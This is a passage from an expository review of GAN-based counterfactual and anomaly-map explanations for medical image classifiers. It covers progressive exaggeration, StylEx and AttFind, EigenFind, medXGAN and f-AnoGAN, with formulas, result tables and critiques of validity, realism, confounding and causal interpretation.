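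The GAN is conditional, so its generator and discriminator both receive $c$ in addition to the latent code or image. The value of $c$ is rounded into one of ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). The bin number adjusts the generator's internal layers, so the same latent code can produce ten different X-rays. The discriminator receives each real X-ray with the bin in which the classifier placed it, and the doctors' labels aren't used directly. The discriminator can therefore learn what X-rays look like when this classifier gives them, say, a 75% probability of effusion.

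The discriminator's score for an image $x$ and bin $n$ has two parts:

$$D(x, n) = r(x) + \sum_{i<n} v_i^{\top}\phi(x)$$

The first part, $r(x)$, measures how real the image looks. The second measures how well the image fits the bin. In this part, $\phi(x)$ is a list of features the discriminator extracts from the image, and each $v_i$ is a learned list of weights. The sum for bin 7 contains every term in the sum for bin 6, plus one more. This overlap encourages images for neighbouring bins to differ only slightly. Without it, the discriminator would treat the bins as ten unrelated categories, and nothing would keep the images for bins 6 and 7 similar.

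This alone doesn't guarantee that the classifier will return the requested probability, so the generator's objective includes a classifier-consistency loss. If $p$ is the classifier's probability for the redrawn image, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, c) = p\log\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

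If the user asks for 0.9 and the classifier returns 0.6, the loss is 0.31. If it returns 0.85, the loss falls to about 0.01. Overshooting also raises the loss, so a request for 0.6 that produces 0.95 gives 0.33. GANterfactual's term always pushes towards certainty, but this one is lowest at whatever probability the user requests, which makes a graded series possible.

The remaining term is the reconstruction loss, which is there to keep the patient the same. It applies to two images. One is the X-ray redrawn with $c$ set to the classifier's original probability, which should simply reproduce the input. The other goes to a different probability and back again, as in CycleGAN. The 2019 design compared these images with the original pixel by pixel. On a chest X-ray this gives little weight to anything small, so Singla and colleagues brought in two more networks:

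$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\sum S_j(x)\odot|x - x'|}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(O(x)\,\Vert\,O(x')\bigr)$$

The segmentation network $S$ outlines the heart and lungs, and $S_j(x)$ selects the pixels of region $j$. The loss averages the error within each region, then adds the averages. Suppose the heart fills a tenth of the image and has an average error of 0.2, while everything else has an average error of 0.02. In a plain average over all pixels, the heart accounts for about half of the total error. Averaging by region raises its share to about 90%, so training puts much more weight on reproducing the heart accurately.

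The object detector $O$ draws boxes around devices such as pacemakers in the original X-ray and estimates the probability that each box contains a device. It then does the same for those boxes in the redrawn image, and the loss rises if the probabilities differ. Neither network had much training data. The researchers trained the segmentation network on 385 X-rays from other collections, and the detector on about 300 X-rays for each type of object, which they labeled with hand-drawn boxes.

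The full objective combines the three parts:

$$\min_{E,G}\max_D\; \lambda_{\text{cGAN}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}} + \lambda_f\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ contains the classifier-consistency loss and the discriminator's score for the bin. Once training is over, explaining a new X-ray takes one pass through the encoder and one pass through the generator for each step of the series. Singla and colleagues checked the series by sorting X-rays into five groups according to their original probability and redrawing each one for all ten bins. In every group, the classifier's average output rose with the requested probability.

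Training the GAN requires the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, and either the classifier's training data or something equivalent. This is more access than a black box would allow, although the classifier is described as one. A developer has the gradient and the data, but a hospital that has bought a closed product usually doesn't.

### Validity and realism on chest X-rays

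Singla and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,000 chest X-rays. They trained separate explainers for enlarged heart, effusion and edema, then used them to redraw X-rays that the classifier had given a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, aiming for the opposite extreme. They compared the results with those of CycleGAN and xGEM, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2018. For each new image, xGEM searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder instead of a GAN.

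The realism score in the table below is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes two sets of images through a network that extracts features, and measures how far apart the averages and the spread of those features are:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \mu_c \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma + \Sigma_c - 2(\Sigma\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features for real images, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are those for the redrawn images. A lower score is better. Singla and colleagues divided the scores by CycleGAN's, so CycleGAN's score is always 1.

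| | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Edema |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity** | | | |
| Progressive exaggeration | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| xGEM | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| CycleGAN | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| **FID, negative redrawn as positive** | | | |
| Progressive exaggeration | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| xGEM | 12.5 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| CycleGAN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FID, positive redrawn as negative** | | | |
| Progressive exaggeration | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
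| xGEM | 5.6 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| CycleGAN | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CycleGAN's validity is again poor, although these figures are not comparable with those of Mertes and colleagues, who counted any change of class. Here the probability had to change by more than 0.8, so an image that lowered it from 0.85 to 0.10 would have failed. CycleGAN was also trained on fewer X-rays, with 2,000 in each of its two collections, while each progressive explainer had at least 25,000 in total. However, the collections were sorted by the classifier's own scores, above 0.9 and below 0.1, which was not the case in the GANterfactual test. Even with this advantage, CycleGAN did not reliably change the decision. It did worst on the enlarged heart, as expected from its trouble with shape, and best on edema, which appears largely as haze.

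CycleGAN scores best on realism, but the measure used, FID, favours methods that change the images little. FID compares the original X-rays with their redrawn versions, so an explainer that returned every image unchanged would get a perfect score. Adding a perfectly realistic effusion to healthy chests would worsen the score, because chests with effusion have different features. Radiology residents who saw some of the images rated CycleGAN's as slightly more like real X-rays, but they also complained that its two images were sometimes almost identical. The comparison with xGEM is more informative, because xGEM has the same validity as progressive exaggeration for enlarged heart and effusion but a much worse FID.

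Singla and colleagues also retrained the explainer with one part of the objective removed at a time. Without the classifier-consistency loss, validity fell to between 0.43 and 0.45. The discriminator still received X-rays sorted by the classifier's probability, so learning what such X-rays look like is a weak substitute for checking the redrawn images against the classifier itself.

Removing the adversarial loss, by contrast, worsened the FID for all three diagnoses (from 146 to 210 for one of the effusion groups, before scaling), yet validity stayed at 0.89, 0.93 and 0.95. The classifier's decision changed almost as often for poor fakes as for good ones. High validity therefore mainly confirms that training met its objective, and is weak evidence that a redrawn image shows a believable change in the body.

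### Keeping the patient the same

With the segmentation and detection networks, the redrawn X-rays kept 63% of other hardware, such as screws, but only 52% of pacemakers. This was still better than with a plain pixel-by-pixel reconstruction loss, which kept 32% and 40%, respectively. With no reconstruction loss, only 19% of pacemakers remained.

The detector that counted the pacemakers was only 80% accurate, and Singla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the shortfall. Its errors can hardly explain all of it, because even if the detector missed one in five of the pacemakers that survived, the true figure would be only about 65%.

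If the explainer removes a pacemaker when it redraws an image, the classifier may be using pacemakers as a shortcut for detecting an enlarged heart. Singla and colleagues tested this on 300 patients who had a pacemaker and a positive prediction for enlarged heart. They painted over only the pacemaker, using the surrounding image, and ran the classifier again. The predicted probability changed by 0.03 on average. The pacemaker may have mattered more for a few patients, but for most it had little to do with the decision. A reader who saw only the original and counterfactual images could not tell that removing the pacemaker had so little effect.

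### Do the changes fall in the right place?

Singla and colleagues tested their difference maps with the same deletion test used for saliency maps, filling each deleted region from the surrounding image. The difference maps gave the smallest area under the deletion curve, ahead of the gradient-based methods they compared, so the regions that the GAN redraws do seem to matter to the classifier. Filling the deleted regions avoids the worst effects of black patches, although Singla and colleagues note that the classifier behaves inconsistently once much of the image is deleted. A difference map is also far finer than Grad-CAM's 8 by 8 grid, which may help it in a test that ranks individual pixels.

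Singla and colleagues also used two clinical measurements to show what changed in the image. The first is the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest, which they calculated from the segmentation network's outlines. Radiologists usually consider a heart enlarged if this ratio is above 0.5. The second, for effusion, is a detector's score for how healthy the corner at the base of the lung looks. The score should drop when fluid fills that corner.

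| | Real negative | Negative redrawn as positive | Real positive | Positive redrawn as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Score for a healthy lung corner | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

"Negative" and "positive" here refer to the classifier's prediction. All the changes go in the direction a radiologist would expect, and each is far larger than chance would produce, but they differ in size. Making a positive X-ray negative narrowed the heart by 0.14 on average, which left it narrower than the hearts in real negative X-rays. Making a negative X-ray positive widened it by only 0.03, to a ratio a radiologist would call borderline.

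Singla and colleagues conclude that a small widening is enough to change the classifier's decision, but other changes in the redrawn image may also have contributed. Some of the residents noticed changes in the density of the image as well as in the heart, and Singla and colleagues accept that the classifier may have learned to associate such features with the diagnosis. The same may be true of the effusion images. Their corner scores moved only about half of the way from real negatives to real positives, yet nearly all of them changed the classifier's decision.

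The measurements don't show which change the classifier responded to. The discriminator compares each redrawn image with real X-rays from the same bin. If X-rays in the top bin tend to show wide hearts, the generator will learn to widen hearts, even if the classifier relies mostly on another feature that occurs with them. Singla and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the classifier uses clinically relevant information. That is plausible, but to demonstrate it they would have to change only the width of the heart, as they did with the pacemaker.

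### How far past the boundary?

Both methods keep altering the image well past the point where the decision changes, although the usual definition requires a counterfactual image to be as close to the original as possible. Mertes and colleagues aimed for $(0, 1)$ because they wanted changes strong enough to be visible to people without medical training, on whom they tested the images. They suspected that experts would find the same images exaggerated. They also proposed, but did not thoroughly test, a target of $(0.49, 0.51)$, which would keep the output close to the decision boundary because an overshoot to $(0.3, 0.7)$ would add a penalty of 0.07.

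Stopping early may leave the change too faint to see, particularly on an X-ray, where the only difference can be a slight haze. The classifier is also undecided about the resulting image, so the image gives little idea of what a clear case of the other class would look like. Going far past the boundary makes the change visible, but adds changes that weren't needed to change the decision and only make the classifier more certain. The hearts that shrank to a ratio of 0.42 are probably an example. A developer checking whether the classifier relies on shortcuts may well prefer the exaggerated image, because it makes even a weak reliance easier to spot. The image just past the boundary is more useful to a clinician who wants to know how close the classifier was to the other decision.

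A graded series avoids the choice, since it contains both images and shows roughly where the decision changes. It is easy to misread, though. The steps are equal in the classifier's probability, but the visible change between them can vary. An X-ray at 0.8 doesn't show a disease twice as severe as one at 0.4, and the series doesn't predict how the patient's illness will develop.

### Resolution and the number of models

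The graded series also limits image size. Singla and colleagues found that each training batch needed a balanced mix of all ten bins, and they used batches of 32, or about three images per bin. Larger images take more memory, which means smaller batches and therefore fewer bins, so the changes from one image to the next become more abrupt. Singla and colleagues settled on 256 by 256 pixels. At that size, each pixel of a chest film covers more than a millimetre, so thin wires and fine lines may disappear before the explainer processes the image. GANterfactual has no bins to balance and worked at 512 by 512, which is still a much lower resolution than a radiologist sees. Singla and colleagues trained on P100 graphics processors, a 2016 model, and expected newer hardware to allow larger images.

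GANterfactual needs many models when there are many classes, because each CycleGAN translates between only two. A classifier with $k$ classes needs $k(k-1)/2$ CycleGANs, which is 10 for five grades of a disease and 91 for 14 classes. Progressive exaggeration needs one explainer for each finding, and Singla and colleagues trained three of the 14 that would cover every finding of the MIMIC-CXR classifier. With either method, a developer who updates the classifier should also retrain the explainer, because the explainer learned to change the old version's decisions.

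Even a well-trained explainer gives an incomplete explanation. *DISSECT* (2021), which presents a later method for generating counterfactual images, notes that progressive exaggeration finds only one pathway to a different decision. An effusion classifier might respond only to the fluid, only to the drain, or to either one. If both faded together in the single series of images, the reader could not tell how much each had contributed.

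## How can the visual features a classifier responds to be separated and shown one by one?

If a redrawn X-ray differs from the original in three ways, any one of the changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible for the classifier's new decision, so one pair of images has seven possible explanations. Lang and colleagues warn that the most striking or familiar change can hide the others. Redrawing the X-ray with one change at a time would largely show which changes matter, but nobody has labelled these features in advance, and some may not have names yet, so researchers look for them inside the generator.

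### StyleGAN's style coordinates

StyleGAN2 first turns its random list $z$ into another list, $w$, of 512 numbers. Each layer $\ell$ of the generator then computes its own style coordinates from $w$:

$$s_\ell = A_\ell w + b_\ell$$

Training sets the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constants $b_\ell$. Like a classifier, the generator works with feature maps, and each style coordinate controls how strongly one feature map varies. Changing one number in $w$ alters style coordinates in every layer and usually changes several things in the picture, whereas changing one style coordinate directly affects only one feature map and so should change fewer things.

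In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) used classifiers for features such as smiling and grey hair to score how far each number in a list controls at most one feature of a generated portrait. The best possible score is 1. The random list $z$ scored 0.31, $w$ 0.54 and the style coordinates 0.75. A generator for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style coordinates, of which 3,040 affect only colour.

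### StylEx

A StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier may have no coordinate for the feature that the classifier responds to. *Explaining in Style* (2021), from Google, introduced StylEx to solve this problem. An encoder $E$ maps the image $x$ to $w$, and the classifier's output $C(x)$ is added to the end of that list before the generator computes the style coordinates. The generator then has to reproduce the original image as $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. The training loss is

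$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x)\bigr)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ encourages realistic images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the image changing smoothly as $w$ changes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between the copy and the original. The final term in the loss rises when the classifier's output for the copy differs from its output for the original. If the copy of a retinal photograph loses a few tiny deposits, the pixels hardly change, but the classifier's output may change a lot.

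Unlike progressive exaggeration, StylEx trains its generator only to reproduce images while preserving what the classifier responds to. Changing the coordinates after training produces the counterfactual images.

*Explaining in Style* tested whether the classifier's role in training matters by altering up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 images and counting how often the classifier's decision changed.

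| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Swelling of the central retina in diabetes | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but without the classifier the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas. Medical signs are often small and local, so the retina result is probably the better guide to medicine. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 coordinates to change 94% of the classifier's decisions.

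### The AttFind search

AttFind selects which coordinates to show. It starts with images that the classifier did not assign to the target class, changes each coordinate up and down in every image, and records how much each change raises the classifier's score for that class. It discards any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions, then selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise. It removes the images whose score rose by more than a threshold with this change, since the coordinate is enough to explain them, and repeats the search on the rest.

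In this invented example, a classifier classifies four X-rays, A to D, as free of an enlarged heart. Each number is the rise in the score for an enlarged heart when one coordinate increases. Decreasing any coordinate lowers the score, and the threshold is 0.9.

| Coordinate | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (heart widens) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 (pacemaker appears) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
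| 3 (image darkens) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

AttFind selects coordinate 1 and removes images A and B. On C and D alone, coordinate 2 averages 0.2 and coordinate 3 averages 1.1, so AttFind selects coordinate 3. It then stops because no images are left. After the search, a person looks at the redrawn images and adds the descriptions in brackets.

Removing images makes the list short and varied, but it also leaves out coordinate 2, the pacemaker, which raises the score by 1.6 in half of the X-rays. A developer looking for shortcuts would want to know about the pacemaker, and would do better to rank the coordinates on all the images.

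For a single patient's image, StylEx can show the coordinates with the largest effects one at a time. If no single coordinate changes the classifier's decision, StylEx can add coordinates one after another until the decision changes. One sick leaf needed three changes together before it was classified as healthy.

*Explaining in Style* also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw animations of two attributes and matched another animation to the right one. They were correct 93% of the time for cats and dogs and at least 96% for faces. Others described the age classifier's top attribute in a few words, and all of them used the word "glasses". Everyone already has words for these features, and the test included no medical images.

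### Eight medical classifiers and a panel

Lang and colleagues (*eBioMedicine*, April 2024) built a four-step procedure around StylEx. They train a classifier and check its accuracy on new images, train a StylEx generator on the same data, search for the coordinates that affect the classifier, and show the results to a panel of experts.

They dropped the first 2,048 of the 5,952 coordinates, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, and counted how often the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.15. To be kept, a coordinate generally had to cause such a change in about 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of one class. They adjusted these cut-offs by hand to leave roughly ten coordinates per classifier. Unlike AttFind, this search doesn't remove images along the way, so it could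 keep the pacemaker in the example above.

They applied the procedure to eight prediction tasks.

| Image | Prediction | Area under the curve | Attributes found | Attributes the panel reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Poor control of blood sugar | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
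| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | Self-reported sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race (self-reported) | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers with an area under the curve of at least about 0.8, so that there would be a real signal to explain. Four classifiers fell below that, and those for blood sugar and smoking were well below. The attributes found for these four may still show what the classifiers respond to, but they are weaker evidence about the conditions themselves.

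The X-ray panel consisted of a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, an expert in human–computer interaction and a scientist with experience across medical specialties. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. The clinicians first described what changed in five animated examples of each attribute. The social scientists then added their interpretations, and everyone read all the notes before the group discussed them.

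Several attributes matched signs doctors already look for. Spokes of cloudiness in the lens and a dimmer red reflection from the pupil raised the prediction of cataract. Less visible blood vessels on the white of the eye raised the prediction of low haemoglobin. In the retina, narrower arteries were associated with high blood pressure and wider veins with smoking. On chest X-rays, a larger left ventricle and a wider space between the lungs raised the prediction of abnormality. These results suggest that the method can find real signs when the classifier uses them.

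Two of the features probably reflect confounding. The coordinate that thickened eyeliner raised both the prediction of low haemoglobin and the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. Exposure affected the prediction of abnormality on X-rays, perhaps because sicker patients are often X-rayed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. The abstract links it to underexposure, while the results describe darker, overexposed images.

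A higher collarbone made the race classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones sit higher on front-to-back X-rays, the view that portable machines usually take. In this dataset, front-to-back views made up 69% of X-rays of Black patients and 76% of those of white patients. The panel had expected a higher share among Black patients, because they have higher rates of hospital admission. More conspicuous bones made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black. Bone density might explain this, but the panel declined to treat it as a biological difference, because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors could also affect bone.

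**New hypotheses.** Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. The panel suggested this might reflect disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes. In retinal images, the predicted probability of male sex rose when vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were more visible. Earlier research suggested the opposite, so the panel suspected that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation within the dataset explained the result.

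Experts can easily explain a result after the fact, as they did with a grey ring around the cornea. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts expected the ring to go with poor blood sugar control, because the ring comes with age and control tends to worsen with age. The classifier instead associated the ring with better control. The panel then proposed that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving healthier older patients in the data. The researchers checked this idea against plots of the data, but if a panel can find a good reason for either result, its agreement with one is weak evidence for that result.

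The panel discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes the search found. One expert for each type of image chose them in advance, partly by whether the change was clear and whether it seemed physiologically plausible. This saves time, but it favours attributes that seem medically plausible over strange ones that might be shortcuts. The share of known signs among the 15 is therefore a poor estimate of how much these classifiers rely on real signs of disease. Lang and colleagues also report attributes that the experts could see changing but could not describe or explain.

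### What the attributes say about cause

Lang and colleagues state that their method "was not designed to assess causality". They describe the attributes as hypotheses and point out that a prediction model doesn't show whether a supposed cause came before its effect.

When StylEx thickens the eyeliner in a photograph and the predicted probability of low haemoglobin rises, the altered image caused that rise. *Explaining in Style* notes that the average change may be viewed as an estimate of a causal effect. That effect is on the classifier's prediction, though, and eyeliner doesn't lower anyone's haemoglobin. To test whether eyelid colour is related to blood sugar, researchers would have to measure both in new patients and account for age, make-up and medication.

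Changing one coordinate can alter correlated features together, as well as details that nobody noticed, so even the claim about the classifier applies to all of those changes combined. Lang and colleagues don't recommend the method for clinical use because it may not consistently explain the classifier's output for a particular patient.

### EigenFind

Testing thousands of coordinates on every image is slow. Atad and colleagues trained a StylEx-like system for three findings on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They replaced AttFind, which by their count would test 3,040 coordinates, with a faster search called EigenFind. EigenFind uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the coordinates vary most. Each direction is a fixed mixture of many coordinates. EigenFind tests only the top eight directions and ranks them by their average effect on the classifier's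 score.

The researchers compared the two searches on 600 randomly chosen images for each finding. They counted an image as explained if a search found a version of it that changed the classifier's decision.

| | AttFind | EigenFind |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94% | 94% |
| Enlarged heart | 96% | 95% |
| Effusion | 94% | 91% |
| Search time | 12 hours | 5 minutes |

EigenFind is therefore much faster and nearly as good at changing decisions, but it separates features less well than individual style coordinates do. A direction that mixes many coordinates can easily change many features, and the radiologists' evaluation suggests that this happened.

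The radiologists first listed the main and secondary signs of each finding. Atad and colleagues then took ten images classified as healthy, moved them along each of the three strongest directions for that finding, and asked which of the listed signs had appeared. Most of the main signs appeared, but every direction produced at least two signs from the list. Some images also changed in ways associated with age. A developer could conclude that the generator draws believable disease, but could not tell which of the signs changed the classifier's decision. Because the test used only ten starting images per finding and a list of expected signs, it was better suited to confirming known signs than to finding unexpected ones.

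### Separating anatomy from disease

Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, in *medXGAN* (2022), try a simpler separation, with only two parts. Their generator takes one list, $z_1$, for the patient's anatomy and another, $z_2$, for disease. For a healthy image $z_2$ is always zero, and for a diseased one it is random, on the reasoning that a body can be healthy in one way but diseased in many. Training adds a term to the ordinary GAN objective:

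$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_C(y \mid G(z_1, z_2))\bigr]$$

This is small when the classifier assigns the generated image to the intended class $y$. To explain a real scan, Dravid and colleagues search for the two lists that best reproduce both the scan and the classifier's output. They then set $z_2$ to zero, keep $z_1$ fixed, and subtract the healthy version from the diseased one.

medXGAN was tested on small images, 128 by 128 pixels for COVID-19 X-rays and 64 by 64 for MRI scans of brain tumours. Replacing the pixels highlighted by its difference map with the image's average brightness lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.91 on X-rays and 0.97 on MRI. For pixels highlighted by Grad-CAM, the drops were 0.83 and 0.89. These results favour medXGAN, although on X-rays the reported spread was at least as large as the gap between the methods.

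However, the separation between "anatomy" and "disease" is less clean than these names suggest. The added term rewards encoding in $z_2$ anything that makes the classifier give the intended answer. If the classifier uses a drain to detect effusion, this includes the drain as well as the fluid. The objective also does not directly penalise changes to the ribs or heart when $z_2$ changes. In the examples Dravid and colleagues show, the anatomy stays much the same, but reconstructions of scans unlike the training data, such as heavily zoomed ones, lost many details.

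*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) similarly uses StyleGAN2 to split each image into a part common to two groups of patients and a part that distinguishes the groups, then swaps the distinguishing part between images. It also edits the generator's feature maps instead of $w$, which preserves more detail. Since it uses no classifier, it has the same weakness as CycleGAN.

### Does one coordinate equal one medical feature?

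In *Real World Relevance of Generative Counterfactual Explanations*, Sankaranarayanan, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) showed that changing specific numbers in a GAN's latent space could reverse a classifier's decision about pneumonia. They also showed individual latent factors to a radiologist, who found some of them clinically informative, while others may have captured spurious correlations. A latent factor can therefore affect the classifier's decision without corresponding to a medical sign. The study involved only one radiologist and one diagnosis, so it can't establish how common this is.

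The best direct test of the assumption used images of faces. Wu and colleagues examined the 30 most relevant coordinates for each of 26 facial attributes. For 16 attributes, they found at least one coordinate that controlled the attribute by itself, but they found none for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Grey hair is a single visible property, whereas looking young depends on skin, hair and the shape of the face. Many diagnoses also depend on several features. Heart failure, for instance, can show on an X-ray as a large heart, swollen vessels and fluid in several places, so there is little reason to expect one coordinate to control all of these signs and nothing else.

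One feature can also be spread over several coordinates. Lang and colleagues left some attributes out of the panel's review because these seemed to show a similar change in different places. A search that tests coordinates one at a time may underestimate such a feature's effect, or miss the feature if each coordinate's effect is below the threshold.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a measure that would suit medical images. They change one attribute by a set amount and measure how much the outputs of classifiers for other attributes change. A developer could adjust a coordinate that supposedly widens the heart and, at each step, measure the heart's width, the lung corners and the probability of a pacemaker. If only the width changes, the label is probably accurate. Lang and colleagues did part of this by tracking predicted sex and age, which is how they connected the eyeliner to sex.

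Some work from 2025 and 2026 no longer relies on single coordinates. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) start with a concept that the user chooses and look for a direction for it in an autoencoder's latent space. Moving along that direction exaggerates or reduces the feature on a chest X-ray. The feature has a name from the start, but the method can only show features that somebody thought to ask about, so it would probably miss one as unexpected as eyeliner. Maksudov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

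Sparse autoencoders also search for features automatically. They rewrite a model's internal description of an image as a list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each number will stand for one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies them to large medical image models, and has a vision-language model describe each number from the images that activate it most. *SCALE* (2026) uses one to make counterfactual microscope images of cancer tissue, expanding a description of 1,536 numbers to 12,288, each a candidate concept. To edit an image for one concept, *SCALE* finds the ten image tiles that activate it most, averages their complete lists, and uses that average to steer the change. The edit therefore uses the whole pattern that occurs with the concept, not just the number meant to represent it.

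## What can be shown when the GAN itself makes the prediction?

Anyone can check a counterfactual image by running the classifier on it again. When the GAN itself makes the prediction, there is no separate classifier to run, and what the image should be faithful to depends on what the GAN learned to generate.

### Anomaly detection with AnoGAN and f-AnoGAN

Thomas Schlegl and colleagues introduced AnoGAN in 2017. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first use of a GAN for anomaly detection. Schlegl's team trained it only on healthy optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are cross-sections of the retina made with light, so the generator should only be able to draw healthy retinas. For a new scan, AnoGAN searches the latent space for the list $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is most like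 the scan. Anything in the scan that is missing from this best match counts as suspicious. The method needs no outlines of disease, and in principle it can flag a disease that nobody thought to look for.

The search takes many steps for every image. Schlegl and colleagues' faster version, f-AnoGAN (2019), uses an encoder $E$ to find the list in one pass. *Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening* (2020) describes three ways they trained the encoder: on generated images, on real images, and on real images with guidance from the discriminator. The guided version minimises this loss, as written out in *AutoQC-Bench*, a benchmark for microscope images:

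$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x - G(E(x))\rVert^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\lVert f(x) - f(G(E(x)))\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $f(x)$ is a list of $n_d$ features from an inner layer of the discriminator, and $\kappa$ is the weight given to the features. A new scan's anomaly score is the same sum calculated for that scan.

An invented scan has four pixels with brightnesses 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, where the last is a bright deposit. f-AnoGAN reconstructs them as 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The squared differences are 0, 0.01, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.065. Suppose the discriminator has two features, with values of 1.0 and 0.2 for the scan and 0.6 and 0.4 for the reconstruction. Their squared differences average 0.10. With $\kappa = 1$, the anomaly score is 0.165. The residual map, which serves as the explanation, shows the pixel differences of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.5, so the deposit stands out.

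If faithfulness means showing what produced the score, this map does well on the pixel part, which is calculated from the differences the map displays. Few explanations of a classifier are so directly connected to its output. But the map leaves out the feature part, which supplies about 61% of the score in this example, so a scan could score high with an almost blank residual map. Dropping the feature part would solve this, possibly without making detection much worse, since *Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening* notes that AnoGAN gave good results with the pixel part alone.

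### Why healthy tissue lights up

The second pixel in the example is healthy, but the map still gives it a value of 0.1. According to *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), such reconstruction errors, especially in brightness, cause many false positives in residual maps. Small errors also add up. Suppose a lesion covers 20 pixels of a 64 by 64 scan, and the reconstruction is off by 0.5 in the lesion and by 0.05 everywhere else. The lesion adds $20 \times 0.25 = 5$ to the sum of squared errors, while the 4,076 healthy pixels add about 10, so about two-thirds of the pixel part of the score comes from healthy tissue.

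Real errors can be larger than that. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in digital pathology using GANs* (2021) measured how well GANs reconstruct healthy tissue in microscope images, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for a closer match. f-AnoGAN averaged 16.6 and a version based on StyleGAN2 averaged 28.7, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 15% and 4% of the full brightness range. With f-AnoGAN, a lesion that differs from healthy tissue by less than 15% of that range could easily go unnoticed among the errors.

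Some errors arise because the generator has learned only part of the healthy range, which is the mode collapse described earlier. Others occur in fine detail, which f-AnoGAN still has difficulty reproducing, according to the survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*. Errors also occur at edges. If the generator draws the boundary of a retinal layer one pixel too high, a bright line appears along the whole boundary, whereas the same shift within an even area would hardly show.

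A healthy scan can also differ from the training scans for reasons unrelated to the reconstruction's quality. Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI*, explain that a scanner with a different magnetic field strength can change the image's brightness, and a model may treat healthy regions as abnormal as a result. Normal ageing also often enlarges the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the same enlargement in a young patient may be a sign of disease. A GAN trained mostly on young brains would probably flag many healthy old ones as abnormal.

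A more accurate generator doesn't fully solve the problem. Behrendt and colleagues describe a trade-off in which blurred reconstructions cause false alarms, but very accurate ones tend to copy the lesion too, so it disappears from the residual map. Mislabelled training data can have the same effect, because if some of the "healthy" scans contain disease, the generator learns to draw that disease.

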